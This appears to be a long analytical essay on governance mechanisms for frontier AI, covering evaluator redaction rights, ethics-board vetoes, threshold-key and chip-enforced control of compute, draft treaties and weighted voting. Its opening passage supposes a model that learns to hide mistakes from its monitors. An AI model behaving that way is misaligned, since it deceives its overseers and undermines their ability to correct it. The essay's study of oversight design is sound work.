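A right of redaction is much weaker than a veto over a whole report, because publication is the default. If an evaluator finds that a model has learned to hide mistakes from its monitors, a company with a full veto could keep this secret. A company with a right of redaction could remove details of how the monitors work, which it has good reason to do, but the finding would still appear. However, if the company decides what counts as confidential, it could remove the example that makes a finding convincing and leave a sentence too vague to worry anyone. Readers would have some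 warning if the evaluator could report how many passages the company removed and on what subject.

Delays can also be more harmful than they appear, because a report that arrives two months late may concern a model the company has already replaced.

The company's strongest influence over an evaluator comes from its power to decide whether to renew access, rather than from the redaction clause. An evaluator who has spent months learning how a company works has something to lose by annoying it, much as Meta's Oversight Board may worry about its next round of funding. Fixing the length of an access agreement in advance and publishing the conditions for ending it would each make a retaliatory withdrawal easier to spot.

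### Binding vetoes for ethics boards

Since companies can ignore advice, some researchers want ethics boards to have the power to stop a project. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a veto for AI research with military uses. It would apply to the transfer and deployment of research, but not to inquiry or publication. The body could use it only in response to set triggers, such as a credible risk of weaponisation or of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. Members would decide collectively and be protected from retaliation, and those affected by a veto could appeal. Communities exposed to the technology would have votes equal to those of the technical experts.

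Their argument starts from competition. In their model, each institution chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

0.8(1 − r)r̄ + 0.3r − 0.6r²

where r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the advantage of being less careful than others, the second is the prestige of restraint and the third is its cost. With these numbers, each institution ends up choosing 0.15. If all of them could commit to the same level, they would do best at about 0.39. A binding rule could therefore help institutions that already want to be more careful but can't afford to go first.

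The model is less useful as evidence that a veto would work, because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable and produces whatever restraint the rule requires. Veto holders in the model therefore never misjudge a case or serve someone else's interests. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that hostile actors might capture the mechanism.

How hard it would be for a company to stop a committee from using its veto depends on the committee's internal rule. Suppose the committee has nine members. If five must agree to a veto, the company can prevent one by controlling five members. If any three can veto, the company has to control seven, but a rival who controls three can stop a harmless project. If any single member can veto, the company has to control all nine and the rival needs only one. The appeal procedure matters most under this last rule, because it is the only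 check on a mistaken or malicious veto.

Medical research offers a precedent for giving an oversight board a veto without requiring its members to be unanimous. In the United States, a university's officials may not approve a study on human subjects that its review board has rejected, although they may stop one that the board has approved. The board decides by a majority of the members present.

Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's white paper for recommending at least seven committees and oversight structures to companies adopting AI, describing the result as a "veto chain" in which any single objection stops the work. Responsibility also spreads so thinly that each committee may assume another has done the serious checking.

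If seven bodies must all approve a project and each independently approves 90 per cent of good projects, about 48 per cent of good projects get through. A project that goes to them in turn waits an average of about three and a half months for meetings if each body meets monthly, or more than ten months if they meet quarterly. Seven committees that each decide by majority can therefore work like one committee that needs unanimity, a rule that tended to block good proposals in laboratory groups. Sending the project to all seven at once would cut the average wait to less than a month if they meet monthly, but it wouldn't change how many projects pass.

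The chain is less of a problem if the committees look for different faults and rarely reject good projects. If each committee approved 99 per cent of good projects, 93 per cent would pass all seven. According to the critique, organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance may still want some deliberate friction.

Sahoo and colleagues share the Stanford critique's objection to spreading responsibility, but their remedy is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of vetoes. In their model, a chain of six actors without a veto leaves only 13 per cent of responsibility enforceable, so they would give one body clear authority to refuse. The Stanford critique would instead reduce the number of bodies that can refuse. A company could do both by giving one board a binding veto over a short list of grave risks, with a deadline for using it, and making the other committees advisory. The company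 would also have to decide in advance whether a project goes ahead if the board misses the deadline. For a risk grave enough to justify a veto, the safer default would be not to proceed.

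## Proposals for multi-party control of frontier AI

A company can overrule or dissolve an oversight board because it still runs the computers. Some researchers want to put the computers under joint control. In their schemes, several governments or companies each hold a digital key, and the hardware will not start a training run, change its safety rules or release a model until at least k of the n keyholders approve. Nobody has yet governed an AI model this way, so the arguments about these designs rest on reasoning and on comparisons with older institutions.

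Secret sharing, one of the two main ways cryptographers divide control, splits a key into pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it. For example, to share the number 7, a designer can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and climbs by 3 with each step to the right, then give three parties one point each, at heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can redraw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One party alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three parties, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

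With a threshold signature, at least k parties jointly produce a digital signature without anyone rebuilding the key, and the hardware checks the signature before acting. This is often the better tool for AI because signatures can cover one training run or one rule change at a time, so the parties can still refuse the next one. By contrast, once k parties have unlocked a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), whoever holds the unlocked copy no longer needs their permission.

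Outside AI, ICANN already uses multi-party control to protect the master key for the internet's domain names. At least three of seven officers must attend whenever staff use the key. ICANN had to postpone a session in February 2020 because a safe would not open. The officers do not disagree about what to sign, whereas rival governments holding keys to one another's data centres would have many disagreements about what to authorise.

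If too few keyholders approve, the result depends on what the keys control. A training run that needs signatures doesn't start, and a rule that needs signatures to change stays as it is. But chips that need a fresh signature every few months stop working.

### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe the most detailed version of such a scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small processor that checks what the chip is doing. The processor might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. It would accept new rules only if a set of "approvers", probably a few major states or blocs, had signed them. A state that changed its mind could not rewrite the rules on its own and would have to start making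 chips without the processor, which would give the others time to react.

In the basic design, every approver must sign each update, and each update expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip whose rules have expired locks down. Expiry forces everyone to install the latest version. Without it, a state could delay installing a new restriction until its rivals had adopted it, and be the only one not bound by it. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

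Expiry also gives each approver enormous power, because refusing to sign new rules shuts down everyone's chips instead of leaving the old rules in place. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. They also consider having chips revert on expiry to a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking down. This ruleset would always allow small-scale computing, and could permanently allow uses that the approvers had once judged safe.

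Suppose three approvers, A, B and C, cap the size of training runs at 10^27 arithmetic operations. New evidence suggests that smaller runs can be dangerous. A wants to lower the cap to 10^25 and B to 10^26, but C wants to keep it at 10^27. The current rules expire on 31 March, and the three fail to agree by then. The table shows what happens next under each design, and what happens if A instead refuses to sign a routine renewal until the others grant it an unrelated favour.

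| Design | C refuses a lower cap | A refuses a routine renewal to win a favour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules never expire | The cap stays at 10^27 | The old rules continue |
| Rules expire, with no extension | All chips lock down unless someone gives way | All chips lock down unless someone gives way |
| Any one approver can extend | C extends, and the cap stays | B or C extends |
| Two of the three can extend | B chooses between extending with C and letting the chips lock down | B and C extend |
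| Rules expire and chips revert to a baseline | Frontier training stops, and small-scale computing continues | Frontier training stops, and small-scale computing continues |

If chips shut down without an extension, the approver that can best do without them has the most bargaining power. If C's economy depends on AI data centres and A's doesn't, C will probably accept a much lower cap. If C has secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips, it can refuse to sign and let everyone else's shut down, a danger Aarne and Petrie single out.

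Letting any one approver extend the rules removes the hostage problem but makes cheating easier. C could publicly sign a cap of 10^26, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, though a state might claim that some were lost in transit. Another idea is to keep each approver's signing key inside a device that records what it has signed and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

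If extending the rules takes two of three signatures, one member can neither shut the system down by refusing to sign nor keep the old rules in force alone. Extensions therefore meet the condition for resisting one captured member in both directions. But A and B could threaten to let the rules lapse unless C made some unrelated concession. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this power if the pair used it to demand more safety or a fairer sharing of AI's benefits.

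A baseline would make a failed negotiation less harmful, because hospitals and businesses could keep using small models. It wouldn't protect a state whose main interest is frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of such research indefinitely. They also expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

When every approver must sign a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the level of safety. In the example, that is C, and a larger group would probably include someone even more tolerant. This depends on the rules starting out loose and staying in force by default. If the cap had started at 10^24, A, as the most cautious approver, would have had the decisive veto and could have limited how far the cap rose. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version of this in which a serious accident persuades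 governments to start with very strict rules and add exceptions as they learn which uses are safe. The weakness of this approach is that better training methods could make even runs under the cap dangerous, and a system that can only loosen its rules could not lower the cap in response.

### Voting shares and cheating

The approvers could instead vote, with some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie write that a major state would then want at least n − k votes so that it could block new rules alone. It would actually need n − k + 1, the size of the smallest blocking coalition. If it held only n − k votes, the other states' k votes would be enough to pass a rule over its objection.

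A state without enough votes to block a rule would have reason to worry that the others could slow down a type of chip or model that only it used, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand blocking shares, which would turn the vote back into a system of vetoes. States might accept fewer votes if they couldn't tell which of them would be the likely target. Buchanan and Tullock assumed this kind of uncertainty, but it seems unlikely to hold while two countries are far ahead of the rest.

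A veto can also protect a cheat. If one state found a flaw that let it ignore the rules on a large number of chips, it could refuse to sign any change and leave its rivals bound. Aarne and Petrie capture the temptation in a simple model of two rival powers. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Let d be the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, and p the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

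W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement holds until p reaches about 0.74. If the chips only report what they are doing, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own limits at once. The cheat's head start is then short, so p might be 0.6, which makes the left-hand side 0.81. If the chips enforce the rules instead, the honest side needs months to free itself. If that raises p to 0.8, the left-hand side is 1.08 and cheating becomes the better choice.

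For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on checking are probably more stable than those based on enforced rules, provided that quick cheating can't bring a decisive advantage. The result is sensitive to W, since a state that values winning at 2 would cheat even when p is 0.6. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less tempting than it may be. Still, if someone finds a way around a rule that nobody can change alone, those who obey it are stuck at a disadvantage.

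### A treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models used in 2025, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

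Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state are two to five years of development away, so their draft treaty relies at first on inspectors with physical access rather than on keys in the chips. They mention shared kill switches and chips that need licences from several parties as ways to discourage governments from leaving the treaty later.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council, starting with two members, the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so a proposal would fail if the two disagreed. A technical body would handle the details under a Director-General appointed by the council, and either member could veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because each additional member would be another government that had to agree to any change.

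Both members have a veto over almost everything, but its effect differs from one decision to the next.

| Decision | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Allow a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The run doesn't start |
| Amend the treaty | The text stays as it is |
| Keep an emergency restriction for longer than 30 days | The restriction lapses |
| Pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour | Either can overrule the technical body's order to pause |
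| Inspect a suspected secret site at short notice | No inspection takes place |

Inspectors from both countries must approve each new training run in writing at the facility, so either government can stop a run that worries it, and anyone who wanted a dangerous run approved would have to persuade both. The limits on training are equally hard to remove, because the treaty has no end date.

The defaults that apply once something has gone wrong are less cautious. AI researchers have been cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10^24 operations would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, and the limit would in effect be 27 times looser. Scher and colleagues propose to restrict research on training methods largely to prevent this. They also point to sudden advances, citing an estimate that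 the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

The Director-General could respond to such an advance by lowering the limit immediately, but the old limit would return after about a month unless both governments approved the change. A government whose companies were well placed to use the new method could therefore end the restriction by withholding approval, without having to argue against it. Keeping emergency restrictions in force unless both governments rejected them would fix this, as a similar change by WTO members once did for dispute rulings. But each government would then have to trust the Director-General with more power than it may be willing to give.

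The weakest point of the draft by Scher and colleagues is probably inspection. They borrow the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and the state to be inspected has no vote. In the draft, an inspection needs the consensus of the council, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. The two countries would continue to spy on each other and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and whistleblowers would have a right to asylum. These measures might reveal a secret data centre, but they would not give inspectors access to it.

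The same rule seems to cover findings that a member has broken the treaty, which would keep the veto over punishment that the Baruch Plan tried to abolish. The draft gets around that veto by letting any party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence act on its own, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes. The council reviews the action afterwards, but either of its two members could presumably block a finding against itself. Enforcement against the two most important powers therefore depends on the threat of force.

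Older treaties give some idea of how consensus between two rivals works. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the consensus-based commissions that the United States and Russia set up to settle disputes under their nuclear arms treaties. The commission for the first treaty resolved the disputes that arose. The commission for its successor treaty stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in February 2023. The arrangement worked while both governments wanted it to, and neither could make the other attend.

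The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, is a closer match for keeping a technical limit up to date. It also decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. Governments there can still tighten their own export controls without Russia's agreement, but a government worried about a rival's AI training could not solve the problem by restricting its own training.

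### Limits that end unless members renew them

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends the opposite default for a similar cap on computing power, which would end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. Finke assumes that governments can't switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their countries' reputations. Under those assumptions, a government that felt trapped would break the agreement, so the agreement needs to include a lawful way to leave.

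The two defaults help different interests. If renewal under Finke's plan takes everyone's consent, an AI company that wanted the limits gone would need to win over only one government, while a company that benefited from the limits, perhaps because they froze its lead over competitors, would need to win over all of them. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the first company would need both Washington and Beijing to agree to lift the limits, and the second would need only one of them to refuse.

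Unanimous renewal would be difficult. Finke has in mind an agreement among 33 governments, those of China and the NATO members. If each were 98 per cent likely to support an extension, independently of the others, there would be about an even chance that all of them did. Finke suggests that renewal by a chosen subset of the parties might be enough. An expiry date also lets companies prepare to expand if they expect the limits to end, and gives lobbyists a date to organise around.

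The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of battleships, shows how much an exit clause can matter. After an initial period, any one party could end the treaty for all of them by giving notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

The exit terms also differ. Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and Finke wants a country to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Few governments with many chips would choose to leave on those terms, and some might decline to join because of them.

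### Weighted votes on the model of Intelsat

Some proposals would not give every member a veto. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, looks to Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The paper describes the founders' 1964 agreement, which tied each country's votes to its use of the system and gave the United States an initial 60.1 per cent. New members could reduce that share, but never below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without American support.

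Important decisions needed the American vote plus another 12.5 per cent, so some European countries had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra share needed for some decisions, including those on budgets and contracts, fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly that share between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good.

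Intelsat's rule limited hold-outs because a member's refusal could block a decision for only 60 days. It also gave the majority a reason to wait out the 60 days instead of negotiating. Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous, probably in part because members knew the majority could eventually decide without them. The organisation reached global coverage by 1969.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note presents its details as a first guess that is almost certainly wrong in places. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the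 votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The eight smaller founders hold too few votes to block a major decision by voting share. The rule that six of the nine founders must agree protects them, because it lets any four block a decision. But the draft treaty text in the note's appendix omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent set aside for later investors as non-voting shares, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or just over two-thirds, and could make even major decisions alone.

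Access to the model's weights would follow a different rule from voting. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the nine founders, six of whom would have to cooperate to unlock them. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought proposes these measures in case the United States tries to seize the project after it builds AGI.

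If each founder can use the switches alone, the project in effect has a unanimity rule, because it can keep running only while none of the nine governments objects strongly enough to shut it down. New Zealand could stop the project over a trade dispute, and a foreign power that had captured one founder could do the same. Requiring two or three founders to act together would make this less likely while still letting the smaller founders respond to an American takeover. The encryption is weaker protection than the switches, because the project has to unlock the weights to run the model, and half of its data centres would be in the United States. It would help only if the hardware prevented the host country from accessing the unlocked weights.

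Intelsat's allies accepted their small share partly because the 1964 rules were temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the permanent rules of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Forethought's draft also provides for a permanent agreement, within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the country that controls most of an AGI project may be much stronger after five years, and Forethought concedes that the country might then be less willing to give up influence, so the smaller founders would be wise to secure their vetoes at the start.

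Researchers have often suggested CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as another model. Its council gives each member country one vote and decides most matters by simple majority, though it tries to come as close to unanimity as possible. An AI project run this way would let a group of small countries outvote the United States, which seems to conflict with Forethought's view that any feasible project has to appeal to the American government. CERN's members also publish their results and have little reason to fear how the others will use them.

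### Whether to keep the veto

Theorists of self-enforcing voting defend unanimity because nobody can make an outvoted state comply. Chips that enforce the rules remove that problem, but a state outvoted on the rules in its own chips cannot delay compliance as it could at the WTO. The better the enforcement, the more reason a government has to demand a veto before it allows the chips into its data centres.

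A veto also guards against abuse. Rules that apply inside every data centre could be used for censorship or economic warfare as well as safety, and Aarne and Petrie want changes to the rules to reflect agreement about real risks instead of one group's political goals. They also suggest that the shutdown that follows a failed negotiation could be seen as a benefit. Their reasoning is that if frontier AI could harm everyone, it may be reasonable to let development continue only while every major power consents.

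That argument is strongest for a narrow veto. Sahoo and colleagues, who would exempt inquiry and publication from their proposed veto, point to nuclear controls, which limit enriching uranium but not studying its chemistry. A key that controls large training runs is similarly limited. The draft superintelligence treaty also restricts research, because its drafters fear that better methods would make limits on computing useless.

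The main drawback of a veto is delay. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If negotiations ran on a three-month cycle, three failures in a row would take nine months, longer than that lead, and in the meantime the old rules would apply to models nobody had in mind when writing them. A security flaw in the chips would be even more urgent. If every approver must sign the repair, a state that has learned to exploit the flaw can block it.

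A unanimity rule also lets any one approver withhold consent to extract concessions, and its leverage grows with the number of things its refusal can shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating the chips that developers use for research from those that run finished models. Research chips would need every approver's continuing consent, while the others would run under baseline rules that no approver could switch off. A hold-out could then stop new training runs but not a hospital's software. The separation works only if the baseline rules can reliably prevent research on chips meant for running finished models, and engineers have not yet shown that this is possible.
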